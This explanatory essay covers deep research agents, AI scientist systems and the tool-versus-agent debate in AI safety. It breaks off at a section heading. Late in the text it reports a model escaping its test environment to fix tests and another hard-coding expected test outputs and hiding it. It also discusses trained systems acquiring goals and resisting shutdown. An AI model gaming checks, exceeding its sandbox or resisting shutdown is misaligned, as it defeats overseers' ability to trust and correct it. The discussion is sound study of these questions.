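# What deep research agents and AI scientist systems show about whether hard questions need an agent

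## The systems and the question they bear on

A deep research system is a language model that searches and reads sources over many steps, then returns an answer or a cited report. An AI scientist system proposes hypotheses, runs experiments or analyses, interprets the results and usually writes them up. Companies and universities have built dozens of both since 2024, and people commonly call both "agents". That word can mean that a system chooses each search based on what the last one found, plans its steps in advance, works on one question for days, or has goals that persist beyond the question. Whether hard questions require all of these properties or only some bears on an older dispute in AI safety about whether a very capable system could remain a tool that answers questions or would have to be an agent with its own goals.

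### From one pass to a loop

A language model generates text one fragment at a time, each based on all the text before it. When it answers a question in one pass, it can use only what it learned in training and what the person typed. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out intermediate steps before answering. This helps a great deal with mathematics and code, but it doesn't give the model any new facts about the world. If the answer depends on yesterday's price list or an experiment nobody has run, the model can only guess.

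The simplest remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Software runs a search with the user's question, pastes the passages it finds into the prompt and calls the model once. In their survey *Deep Research*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out that the model then has to work with whatever the search returned and can't search for more.

A scaffold lifts that restriction. It is the software around a model that gives it tools, stores its notes, repeats its instructions and runs it in a loop. The model can now output a command, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Each call is still a single pass from input text to output text. But the input now includes outside results that partly depend on the model's earlier output, and the loop needs a rule for ending.

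WebGPT, an OpenAI system (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), had about the simplest arrangement of this kind. It gave versions of the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary containing the question, the text at its current place on the page and a little other information. It replied with one command from a short list: send a query to Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage, or stop. Each step began with a fresh context, so the model's only memory of earlier steps was what the summary recorded. Browsing ended when the model issued the stop command, used up its allowed actions, or reached the maximum total length of quotations. The model then wrote an answer from the question and the quotations. In 56% of comparisons, human judges preferred the best version's answers to those of the people who had demonstrated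 how to use the browser.

### From WebGPT to the systems of 2026

Machines that run their own experiments are older than language models. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 2004 "Robot Scientist" that formed hypotheses, tested them and interpreted the results in a closed loop in yeast genomics, and to its successors, Adam and Eve. Language models widened the range of questions such systems could investigate. The AI Scientist, released in August 2024 (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Deep Research Agents*), takes research from an idea to a finished manuscript. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts its cost at roughly $15 a paper.

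Google launched Gemini Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI followed in February 2025 with a product called deep research. OpenAI trained the underlying model on hard browsing and reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful runs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the model learned to plan many steps, react to what it found, and backtrack from a failing line of work to an earlier choice. A run took between 5 and 30 minutes. Also in February, Google researchers described Co-Scientist, which generates hypotheses for working scientists.

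Work along all these lines has continued. In April 2026 Google split its product into Deep Research, which is faster, and Deep Research Max, which uses more computation to search, reason and refine the report (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026, *Deep Research Max*). Both ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and could search a company's private data as well as the web. In October Google announced a newer general model, Gemini 4 Argon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). *Nature* published the Co-Scientist work in May, and Google DeepMind (2026) opened the system to individual researchers under the name Hypothesis Generation. In November Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) presented OpenScientist in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*. This open-source system searches the literature and analyses data on questions that a scientist defines.

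Robot scientists have also returned. Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has fitted the robot Eve with language models and automated reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a closed-loop laboratory for brewer's yeast that identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes. Such laboratories are still unusual. A month earlier, Zitnik (2026) judged in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, was often anecdotal.

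Performance remains uneven even within one company. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

### Two requests, followed through

*Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024) introduced Google's product with the example of a graduate student preparing a presentation on sensors for self-driving vehicles. The student types a question, and Gemini writes a research plan of several steps for the student to revise or approve. The system then searches the web, reads what it finds, picks out something of interest and starts a new search based on it. If a page about laser sensors mentioned a cheaper radar design, for example, the system might search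 for that design next. After a few minutes it writes a report of the main findings, with links to the sources, and the student can ask for changes. The report may contain errors, and the facts it gets right were already on the web.

Users ask an AI scientist system for something nobody has published. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, used their system to look for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The scientist gives the system a research goal in ordinary language, anything from a sentence to a bundle of several hundred papers, along with any constraints. For its cancer drug-repurposing work, the team restricted the system to 2,300 approved drugs.

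Co-Scientist turns the goal into a configuration that lists preferences, constraints, and criteria for a good hypothesis. A Supervisor agent queues tasks and assigns them to specialist agents, each of which is the Gemini model with its own instructions. The Generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, and the Reflection agent reviews them as a journal referee would. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and gives each an Elo rating, a score used in chess that rises with wins and falls with losses. The Evolution agent rewrites the top-ranked hypotheses, while a Proximity agent groups near-duplicates and a Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and passes them to the other agents. The Supervisor periodically computes progress statistics to determine whether the run is finished. The system then outputs a ranked set of hypotheses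 with an overview.

Oncologists chose among the thirty top-ranked candidates, and the team tested five drugs on cultured cells, three of which inhibited the leukaemia cells. The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against the disease. Experts picked three of those for testing, and one, KIRA6, worked. The dose needed to halve growth was 18 times lower in the most sensitive leukaemia line than in non-cancerous control cells. Co-Scientist therefore does only the earlier part of the work that the term "AI scientist" suggests. Gottweis and colleagues hope it will later be connected to automated laboratories.

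### Four properties that "agent" runs together

*Adaptive choice* means picking the next search or experiment in light of what the earlier ones returned. *Planning* means representing several future steps and their order before taking them. Zhang and colleagues have a notation that keeps the two apart. A planning model turns the original question into a plan P, a sequence of subgoals s₁, s₂, … sₙ. For each subgoal another model then writes search queries,

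Qᵢ = M(P, sᵢ, E),

where E is the evidence gathered so far. Adaptive choice is the dependence on E, and planning is the dependence on P. Strike out E, and the system sends queries that it could have written before its first search. Strike out P and its subgoals, and the system works from the question and whatever has turned up.

WebGPT worked in that second way, so it had adaptive choice without planning. Each command answered to the current page, and the scaffold stored no list of steps to come. (The network may have anticipated later steps internally. The design neither required that nor recorded it.)

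*Persistence* means continuing to work on the same question through obstacles and changing the method where needed. A system can plan without persisting. For example, a program might ask a model for ten subquestions, search once for each and write up the results, even if four of the searches found nothing. Co-Scientist is more persistent. It keeps reworking its top-ranked hypotheses, passes criticism from one round to the next, and saves its state so that a run can resume after a component fails.

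A *standing goal* is an aim that outlasts the assigned question and would also guide the system on other tasks. Nothing in Co-Scientist's published design gives it one. Its memory stores the state of a computation for one research goal, and when the scientist brings another, the criteria come from the new goal. Zhang and colleagues consider it a weakness that many deep research systems treat each question as an isolated problem.

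Repeated work on one assignment can look like a standing goal. Haas and Tadepalli suggest that a company might run Deep Research Max as a nightly scheduled job, so that analysts have new reports in the morning. The aim then persists in the scheduler and in the people who set it up, not in the agent. OpenAI's Dots, the subject of International Business Times' *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (2026), is labelled "always-on", which may also mean only that it has a long assignment. To find a standing goal, one would have to give the system an unrelated task and observe the old aim affecting how it does that task.

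The question whether hard questions need an agent then comes apart into four claims:

1. To answer hard questions well, a system must choose later searches or experiments in light of earlier results.
2. It must represent several steps ahead, and their order, before taking them.
3. It must keep working on the question through obstacles.
4. It must have aims that outlast the question.

Someone can accept the claim about adaptive choice and reject the one about standing goals without contradiction, and evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for another.

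The words "must" and "hard" in these claims need to be defined. Read strictly, "must" means that no system lacking the property could ever succeed. One counterexample would refute that, and no experiment could establish it. Experiments can test the comparative claim that, with the same model and the same spending, systems with the property answer more hard questions correctly than systems without it. "Hard" cannot just mean "beyond a single pass", because the need for something more would then follow by definition. A common but rough measure of difficulty is the number of hours a skilled person would take. OpenAI found that the success rate on its own expert-level tasks tracked a task's estimated economic value more closely than the hours it would take a person.

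### Reading the evidence

The most direct evidence comes from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure what it contributes. Gottweis and colleagues ran several on Co-Scientist. Access to search kept the Reflection agent from passing hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible. A debate-style prompt improved the rankings and made them less sensitive to the order in which the hypotheses appeared. Refinement by the Evolution agent raised quality substantially. But removing one component can change several properties of a system at once. The Evolution agent adapts by revising hypotheses in light of earlier results, but it also adds a good deal of computation, which helps by itself, so the ablation doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting.

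That is why comparisons with equal computation matter. Nakano and colleagues had WebGPT produce 64 answers to a question and kept the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. Judges preferred these answers to the same model's single attempts 68% of the time. The researchers thought part of the gain might come from the extra computation, and part from visiting many more websites and judging what it found with hindsight. A fair test of browsing would give the one-pass model the same amount of computation, to use on many attempts or on longer reasoning. OpenAI found that its deep research model succeeds more often when it may make more tool calls, but more calls also mean more thinking, so the gain could come from either.

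Co-Scientist's advantage over single models is less clear than its laboratory results might suggest. On 15 research goals, its Elo ratings rose with computing time and eventually passed those of every rival, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were competitive with far less computation. Co-Scientist's own automated tournament also produced these ratings, without an independent check. When experts ranked four systems' outputs on 11 of the goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and a system picked at random would average 2.5. The specialist agents in that study ran on Gemini 2.0 models. A component that helped a 2024 model may add nothing to a 2026 model that can do the same work unaided, so any finding that an agent is needed depends on the model used.

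A system's success shows little about which of its parts helped. Three of five drugs worked on leukaemia cells, but that result involved six kinds of specialist agent, a tournament, a curated list of drugs and a panel of oncologists. Any of these may have contributed nothing. To credit the tournament, one would have to let the same oncologists choose five drugs from a plain model's list and run the same tests. WebGPT's advantage over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, is similarly hard to attribute. Every WebGPT model beat every GPT-3 model, but WebGPT had the web, training on human demonstrations and a choice among several attempts. The grading also differed, with people scoring WebGPT and an automatic metric scoring GPT-3.

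Failures are also hard to interpret from the outside. A thin report may result from a poor plan, a poor query under a good plan, stopping too early, or misreading a good page. OpenAI's list of its system's weaknesses at launch included trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, which better planning or more persistence would not obviously fix. Zhang and colleagues complain that researchers mostly judge plans by the accuracy of the final answer, and so can seldom tell whether the plan was at fault.

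A trace, the recorded sequence of a system's reasoning, actions and observations during a run, can show whether a failure came from the model or its scaffold. If a WebGPT answer rests on a single weak source and the trace ends with the command to stop, the model quit early. If the trace ends at the hundredth action, the limit in Nakano and colleagues' evaluations, the scaffold cut the model off while it was still searching. The two answers could be identical, but only the first would be a failure of persistence in the model. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

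## The argument that hard questions need an agent

The dispute over tools and agents began before anyone had built a system that could test it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One reason was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent with a goal of its own. Karnofsky thought a tool was more natural to expect and safer to build. Critics have since replied that a tool would learn less than an agent, that it couldn't write out a long plan in full, and that nothing finishes a long task without something like a desire to finish it.

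### Tools and agents

Karnofsky describes tools and agents as two-step programs with the same first step. The program uses a data set to calculate which action would do best on some parameter, such as journey time or the number of cancer cells killed. In the second step, a tool displays that action, what it would probably lead to along the way, and other actions that also score well, while an agent carries the action out.

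The main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver can follow, adjust or ignore it. Nothing in the software depends on the driver's choice, so there is no reason to expect it to mislead. Karnofsky called it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. A program can score actions without executing them, so a programmer can usually replace the execution step with a display. Karnofsky suspected, without great confidence, that this would hold for intelligence in general, because a system considers and scores options before acting on any of them.

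Co-Scientist served as a tool in the leukaemia work, since oncologists decided which of the drugs it proposed to test. An agent in Karnofsky's sense would have ordered the compounds and started the experiments itself.

To score its options well on a hard question, a program may need data it doesn't have, and collecting data is itself a kind of action. Karnofsky had already answered this objection by saying that a tool treats its data set as fixed. If more data would help, the tool displays what it would collect and why, and a person decides. He suggested that the tool might also have a short list of safe actions it could take without asking, such as calling Google's API. Programmers could extend the list as they learned which human checks were unnecessary.

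By this definition, a deep research system that only searches and reads is still close to a tool. It adds each result to D and uses the larger D in its next calculation, so its later searches depend on its earlier ones. Karnofsky can accept that hard questions require adaptive choice, but in the 2012 post he rejects the idea that the system must also have aims that persist after the question is answered.

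### Learning more by choosing what to look at

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that tools would lose to agents on speed and, more importantly, on intelligence. The speed argument rests on Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest step in a process limits the gain from speeding up the others. If human approval takes half the time of every decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the pace. That gives a trading firm a strong reason to remove the human, but when a scientist has a research question, waiting a day for approval only delays the answer.

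The argument about intelligence starts from the idea that some observations are much more informative than others. Suppose a researcher has 1,024 doses of a drug in rising order, knows that the highest is toxic, and wants to find the lowest toxic dose. Each test shows whether one dose is toxic. If the researcher has to choose every test in advance, they need 1,023 tests to be sure of the answer. If they see each result before choosing the next test, they can start in the middle, discard half the range each time and finish in ten. Branwen cites the general result that, for a simple learning problem of this kind, choosing examples in this way reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

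Branwen gives similar examples from statistics. Researchers who check a trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed trial would use. Shifting an experiment's samples towards whatever is proving hardest to estimate can gain 50% or more over dividing them equally. But Branwen notes that a fixed design is about ideal when all the quantities vary equally and the researcher cares equally about each.

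How much it helps to choose each question after seeing the last answer also depends on which questions are allowed. To identify a number between 0 and 1,023, someone can ask for each of its ten binary digits, and those ten questions work just as well written out beforehand. Literature research is usually more like finding the toxic dose, because a chemist can't search for a compound by name until they have found the name in a paper. How much research systems gain from this in practice has to be tested by experiment.

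If the argument succeeds, it supports adaptive choice but not much more, because Branwen uses "agent" broadly enough to include systems that make very small choices. A neural network that focuses on one part of an image, or varies how long it computes, is taking actions in this sense. So is AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict human moves and then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. None of these systems needs an aim beyond its task, so someone could accept all of Branwen's examples and still expect the best research system to have no goal left once it has answered.

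### An agent can always do nothing

Branwen also offers what the essay labels a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can refrain from every action except communicating, and it is then a tool. Where acting doesn't help, it can do as well as the tool, and where acting helps, it can do better. Let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, let A be the larger set open to an agent, and let V(s) be the quality of the answers that strategy s produces. Then

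max V(s) for s in A ≥ max V(s) for s in T,

because adding options to a set can't lower its maximum.

The proof compares the best possible strategies, but a real system uses the strategy its training found, which may be far from the best. Branwen therefore adds a condition to the claim that agents are no worse than tools: the agent must have enough data to learn to stop acting where acting is useless, and it must look far enough ahead for the benefits of exploring to make up for the steps used. Suppose an agent and a tool each have 100 steps for a question that published papers already answer. If the agent uses 30 steps on experiments before it finds that they don't help, it has 70 left for reading and may well give the worse answer. An agent that never learns this will waste steps on every such question.

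Nor does it make agents necessary. The sign in the formula allows equality, and Branwen grants that a reader might accept the proof and still think agents and tools equally intelligent. For agents to be necessary, there would have to be some standard of answer, q, that an agent can reach and no tool can:

max V(s) for s in T < q ≤ max V(s) for s in A.

The proof does not show that any question needs an agent. To show that, one would have to explain why a tool must fail at a particular kind of question.

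### Long tasks and "wanting"

Nate Soares has made such an argument about tasks that take a long time. Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything and who asked when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares's answer, in 2023, was that the models' apparent lack of desires and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

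1. A long task in the real world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed anyway, a system has to get past each obstacle and then head for the same target again. If each obstacle sent it after something new, it would seldom reach the target it started with.
3. Heading for the same target from many starting points and past many obstacles is what it means to want that target in a "behaviourist" sense, which concerns only what a system does and leaves open what goes on inside it.
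4. A system that reliably succeeds at long tasks therefore wants things in that sense.

Soares uses an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if a blender full of oranges emptied itself, went to the larder, loaded apples and found a socket, people would have some reason to talk about its goals, whatever was happening in its motor. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) summarizes the later book in a similar way, saying that AI has no wants of its own but that one can reason about it as though it did.

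The premise about obstacles fits some hard questions better than others. One participant in the discussion of Soares's argument was inclined to accept it for planning tasks, where events keep disrupting the plan, but not for design tasks. An engineer designing a component hits dead ends, but the laws of physics don't change in response. Many of the questions that people put to deep research systems are like design tasks in this respect, because the relevant papers may be hard to find but don't change during the search.

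The premise about returning to the target is close to a truism, as Soares says, but it applies to whatever does the whole task, which may be a model, a model with its scaffold, or a company. The premise about wanting is a definition, so it can't be false, but it limits what the conclusion means. In the terms used here, a system that "wants" an answer in the behaviourist sense has persistence and enough adaptive choice to get round obstacles. The premises don't require it to keep the same target after the task ends. A system that spends a month on a leukaemia question and overcomes every setback meets the definition even if it spends the next month working just as hard on wheat.

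Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree, and grants that a good chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, since it steers towards checkmate however its opponent plays. That concession also helps the other side, because the program stops steering towards checkmate once the game is over.

### A plan too large to write down

Soares also argued against asking an AI for a complete plan in advance and having people carry it out, which a defender of tools might suggest as a way to avoid the issue. He was replying to *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a lightly fictionalised dialogue about AI oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. In it, John Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Wentworth expects most of the plans near the top to involve acquiring resources and steering events,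 often in ways hostile to human values. The danger would then lie in the search for a plan that works, even if the AI never carried one out.

Soares added that for many tasks nobody could write out the plan. A biologist's second experiment depends on the result of the first, and the third depends on the results of both. For a plan to be followed without the biologist, it would have to specify what to do after every possible series of results.

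Ten experiments with five possible outcomes each are enough to show the problem. The number of different series of results is

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

The plan needs a conclusion for each of these branches and an instruction for every point where someone has to choose an experiment. There is one such point at the start, 5 after the first result, 25 after the second, and so on up to 5⁹ = 1,953,125 before the tenth experiment, for a total of 2,441,406. A scientist who waits for the results makes ten of these choices and draws one conclusion. At one minute per choice, the scientist would spend ten minutes choosing experiments, and the writer of the full plan would spend more than four and a half years.

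The count understates the difficulty, because a surprising result may require new concepts as well as a new experiment. The planner would have to work out those concepts for millions of results that never occur. Soares therefore describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. The instruction "Do some science and digest the results" is short, and whoever carries it out only has to think about the results that occur.

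Some large trees, however, can be compressed without a reasoner. The search for the toxic dose has 1,024 possible endings, but a simple program can handle them all with one short rule: test the middle of the remaining range, discard the half that can't contain the answer, and repeat. This works for any tree with a short rule that still holds when the results are surprising. Soares and others debated whether chess has such a rule. One participant thought a short list of instructions might let a weak player beat a specified expert at least once. A casual player replied that chess depends too much on calculating during the game for any such list to work. In research, it is similarly unclear whether "digest the results" can ever become a rule that needs no intelligence to follow.

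Soares allows that curing cancer might not need a live reasoner, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error could be enough, but this leaves open which tasks do need one. One commenter on the dialogue replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time but plainly fails for chess, so something about the harder tasks must make the difference. The commenter agreed that highly agentic systems would do the tasks better but denied that a system had to be highly agentic to do them very well. Another commenter suggested that whether a task requires a dangerous system depends on how difficult it is and how entangled it is with the real world. On that view, a safe system could probably solve the Riemann hypothesis, which is tricky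 but isolated from the world, while founding a billion-dollar company would probably require a dangerous system.

The plan-size argument strongly supports adapting choices as the work proceeds. It also weakens the case for planning, at least for planning a whole investigation in detail, because it shows how quickly such a plan becomes too large for anyone to write.

### Christiano's objections

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the inference that a competent system must want something. Suppose a system is good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" If it can answer the same question about Y equally well, its skill is in predicting the effects of actions, and the goal comes from the question. A system that finds compounds to kill leukaemia cells and then, on request, finds compounds that protect healthy cells shows no sign of caring about either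 outcome.

Christiano also thought the behaviourist definition conflated wanting something with having a want that people can't control. Language models in a scaffold already propose ways around obstacles when someone asks them to achieve X. By Soares's definition they already want X, so it is hard to see in what sense they had seemed not to want things. Arguments about danger depend on wants that people can't control, but a person can change this kind of want by typing a different prompt. One of Soares's defenders replied that a controllable want is still a want. On this view, people should settle the connection between long tasks and wanting before they argue about whether the wants will stay visible and controllable.

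The disagreement is partly about words, but Christiano pressed for predictions that would give it some content, asking which task AI would be unable to do until it wanted things. The defender offered an example from Soares, in which a model trained only on text from before 1990 is asked what superintelligent machines should do. The model should not be able to come up with certain indirect methods of specifying human values that researchers proposed later. That would be a good test of original thought, but it has little to do with persistence and nothing to do with aims that carry over from one task to another.

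Another participant made a forecast about long tasks, giving 70% odds that by December 2025 AI would write novels comparable in quality to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the participant gave 85% odds that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. A sceptic objected that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like". Much of the dispute has the same measurement problem, which is a good reason to test for adaptive choice, planning, persistence and standing goals separately.

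Christiano did expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in many different settings may come to want reward itself, or something that reliably goes with it. This tendency would grow with general competence and wouldn't depend much on task length. If Christiano is right, training on thousands of short questions might give a system a standing goal, and a system that works for months might have none. Researchers have since looked directly for such reward-seeking.

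### Asking again at every step

A participant in the same discussion gave the obvious answer to the plan-size argument. One can ask for a good next action, carry it out, add the result to the record and ask again, instead of asking for the whole plan at once. In the example of the ten experiments, this takes ten queries and a request for a conclusion. The system never has to account for the millions of results that didn't happen.

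WebGPT worked much like this, with a fresh context at each step. The system as a whole went back to pursuing its goal after a failed search, but each step asked the model only for the next command. The same participant compared the model to an employee who plans only for the short term and whose manager keeps redirecting them, and suggested that companies often reach long-term goals without their individual parts having those goals.

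Soares anticipated this arrangement and didn't find it reassuring. He argued that if people feed observations to an oracle in real time and carry out each action it recommends, often without understanding why, then the oracle is steering events and is what they have to make safe, whatever they call it. This is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't show that the oracle needed a standing goal to answer the question.

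How developers train the answering system may matter more than how often they query it. The participant imagined a six-month project in which a human reviewer rates each hour of work by how promising it seems for the final objective. A model trained on these ratings learns to take actions that look good to a reviewer. If it comes to want anything, it is more likely to want the reviewer's approval than the result six months away. The participant admitted that such training might produce weaker systems than training on final results, and that nobody knew how much weaker. The reassuring picture, in which people write the system's aim into a prompt and a scaffold, could also be wrong, the participant admitted, if most of a system's ability came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained its deep research model by reinforcement learning, so this concession applies to systems already in use.

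### Goals nobody asked for

Soares also claims that a system may acquire goals other than the ones it was trained for, which the premises about long tasks don't establish. Soares uses human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave descendants. It produced people who want good food, warmth and admiration, because pursuing these used to lead to more descendants, but those people later invented birth control. Similarly, a company that trains a system to finish research projects might get one that pursues a mix of things that accompanied finished projects during training. If someone then tried to switch it off, the system would apply its skill at getting past obstacles to that person too.

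Soares acknowledges that this claim has even less argument behind it than the one about long tasks. The evolutionary comparison is also about what training may produce, whether or not success requires it, while the argument about long tasks is about what success requires. Someone could therefore think that no research question needs a standing goal and still worry that the usual way of building research systems will create one.

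In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares combine both ideas and argue that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Their examples include OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values without solving the general problem. Users said the Claude model sometimes hid what it had done.

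The Claude example is good evidence that a trained system can pursue a different target from the one its user intended, and the o1 example is good evidence of persistence. Neither shows an aim that lasts beyond the assignment, because both concern the test in front of the model. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to rapid growth in the length of tasks that AIs can complete, reasoning that longer tasks demand more initiative. The measurements show this growth, but not whether the initiative came from the model, from the scaffold or from better knowledge that left fewer obstacles to overcome.

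### Services and scientists without goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler rejects the assumption, often made in arguments about what agents can do that tools can't, that one system does the whole job. He proposes thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection as a whole can learn to do almost anything. Agents are one kind of product among others, but Drexler denies that they are a "necessary engine of progress".

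Drexler's main example is research and development. Even a demanding design task divides into parts that don't look like the work of an agent, such as proposing candidates, predicting how they will perform, and checking them against requirements. Each part can be highly optimised for a bounded job. People can set the direction and monitor the work without being part of the fast inner loop, which partly answers Branwen's point about delay. Drexler adds that human oversight adds value as well as safety, since people know things about what they want that the specification leaves out.

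A collection of services can keep working on a question the way a hospital keeps treating a patient through changes of shift. So Drexler can accept everything Soares says about returning to the target and still deny that any single component has to do it. The weak point is that a well-connected collection might start to behave like an agent even though nobody designed it to. Drexler says the conditions for avoiding this need further study. He also accepts that the services could be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping people build harmful agents.

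*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) argues that people expect intelligence to come with desires because every intelligence they knew before AI had evolved, and evolution gave each one drives along with its abilities. This weakens Soares's appeal to the human case, since people are a poor guide to whether a system can be competent without desires. It doesn't show that systems trained with rewards are competent without them.

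Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed a research system built from the start to have no goals. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described what they call Scientist AI, which is meant to explain the world without acting to change it or to please anyone. One component produces theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability. Another uses the theories to answer questions. The probability of an answer is an average over the theories, weighted by how credible each one is:

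P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose two theories explain why some patients respond to a drug, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A scientist asks whether patients with a certain mutation will respond. The more probable theory predicts a 90% chance and the other predicts 20%, so the system's answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Testing these patients would also help distinguish the theories, because they predict different response rates. The system can therefore rank experiments by how informative they would be, a person can run the best one, and the result changes the probabilities for the next round.

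This is the kind of adaptive choice Branwen recommends, made by a system with no preference about how the experiment turns out, but someone else has to keep the investigation going. If a person or a simple program repeatedly asks Scientist AI for the next experiment, the combination is persistent, and Soares would say that it wants the answer in the behaviourist sense. Bengio could agree, so long as nothing inside the system prefers one answer to another. Exact calculation over all possible theories is infeasible, so a neural network would have to approximate it. Developers would then need to make sure that training didn't introduce the goals they had left out of the design, which is an unsolved practical problem.

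### What each argument would establish

| Argument | What it supports if it succeeds |
|---|---|
| Branwen: adaptive sampling beats fixed sampling | Adaptive choice, where one result shows what to ask next |
| Branwen: an agent can imitate a tool | None of the four claims; agents do no worse if they learn when not to act |
| Soares: a full plan is too large to write | Adaptive choice, and some doubt about detailed planning |
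| Soares: long tasks require returning to the target | Persistence, with adaptive choice as the means |
| Soares: acquired goals may differ from intended ones | None of the four claims; standing goals might arise without being needed |
| Christiano: the same system may serve X or Y | That standing goals are unnecessary |
| Karnofsky, Drexler and Bengio: the work can go on without an agent | That standing goals are unnecessary; persistence can come from people or software |

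Nobody in this debate makes a real case for planning as a separate requirement. Soares often mentions long-term plans, but the argument depends on revising them. None of the arguments on either side shows that answering a hard question requires an aim that continues after the question is answered.

If Branwen is right, systems that choose each search based on the results of the last one should beat systems that send a fixed list of searches, given the same model and the same spending. The gap should widen as questions get harder, though agents that can't tell when to stop acting should lose some of that advantage. If a fixed list did just as well on hard questions, the argument from sampling would matter much less for research than it does for clinical trials.

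Soares should expect systems that succeed on long projects to have a strong tendency to return to the original question after setbacks. As models improve, more of that tendency should come from the model, so removing the scaffold's reminders should do less and less harm. Christiano should expect a new instruction to redirect even a very persistent system, and fresh queries at each step, with good notes, to perform nearly as well as one continuous run. Drexler and Bengio should expect teams of bounded components, with people approving the experiments, to take longer than a single autonomous system but reach answers about as good.

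Many of these predictions are compatible. For example, a model could keep working on a question for weeks without reminders and then drop it as soon as its user asked about something else. The test for a standing goal, which gives the system an unrelated task after a long assignment, would separate the two sides. If the system handles that task just as a fresh copy of the same model would, it didn't need a standing goal to persist with the assignment.

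## Searching where each step depends on the last

The advantage of adaptive choice is harder to predict with a search engine than in the toxic dose example, because a well-worded query can return a page that contains the whole answer, and a model may be able to answer without searching. The advantage depends on the question, the search engine and the model, and researchers have now varied all three.

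### The search loop

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe web research as a loop with only three actions: search, fetch a page, or stop. At step t the system has a history hₜ, which consists of the question q, its actions so far and the results they returned. A policy, π, is a rule that turns a history into the next action:

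aₜ = π(hₜ).

If the action is a search, the system sends a query and receives a ranked list of results, each with a title, a web address and a short excerpt. If it is a fetch, the system receives the text of one page. The scaffold adds the action and its result, oₜ, to the history,

hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ),

and the policy chooses again. When it chooses to stop, or reaches a limit on the number of steps, the system writes an answer from what the history contains. In a deep research system the policy is a language model and the history is the text in its prompt.

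Simpler designs leave out part of this. A model that answers from memory uses only q. A model that retrieves once before answering also uses a set of results, but its query depends on q alone. A system with a fixed list of searches may send dozens of queries, but all of them are written before it sees any results. Another design runs many separate attempts and selects one answer by a vote or a check. Each attempt may adapt to its own results, but those results don't enter the history of any other attempt.

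Many systems fall between a fixed list and a strict loop of one search at a time. They send several queries at once, read the results and then write another batch. *CHART* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the budget of such a system as T × P, where T is the number of turns and P is the number of searches allowed in each turn. Twenty-five turns of one search and five turns of five both allow 25 searches, but a system with 25 turns can change course 24 times, while one with five turns can do so only four times.

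### A thousand linked pages

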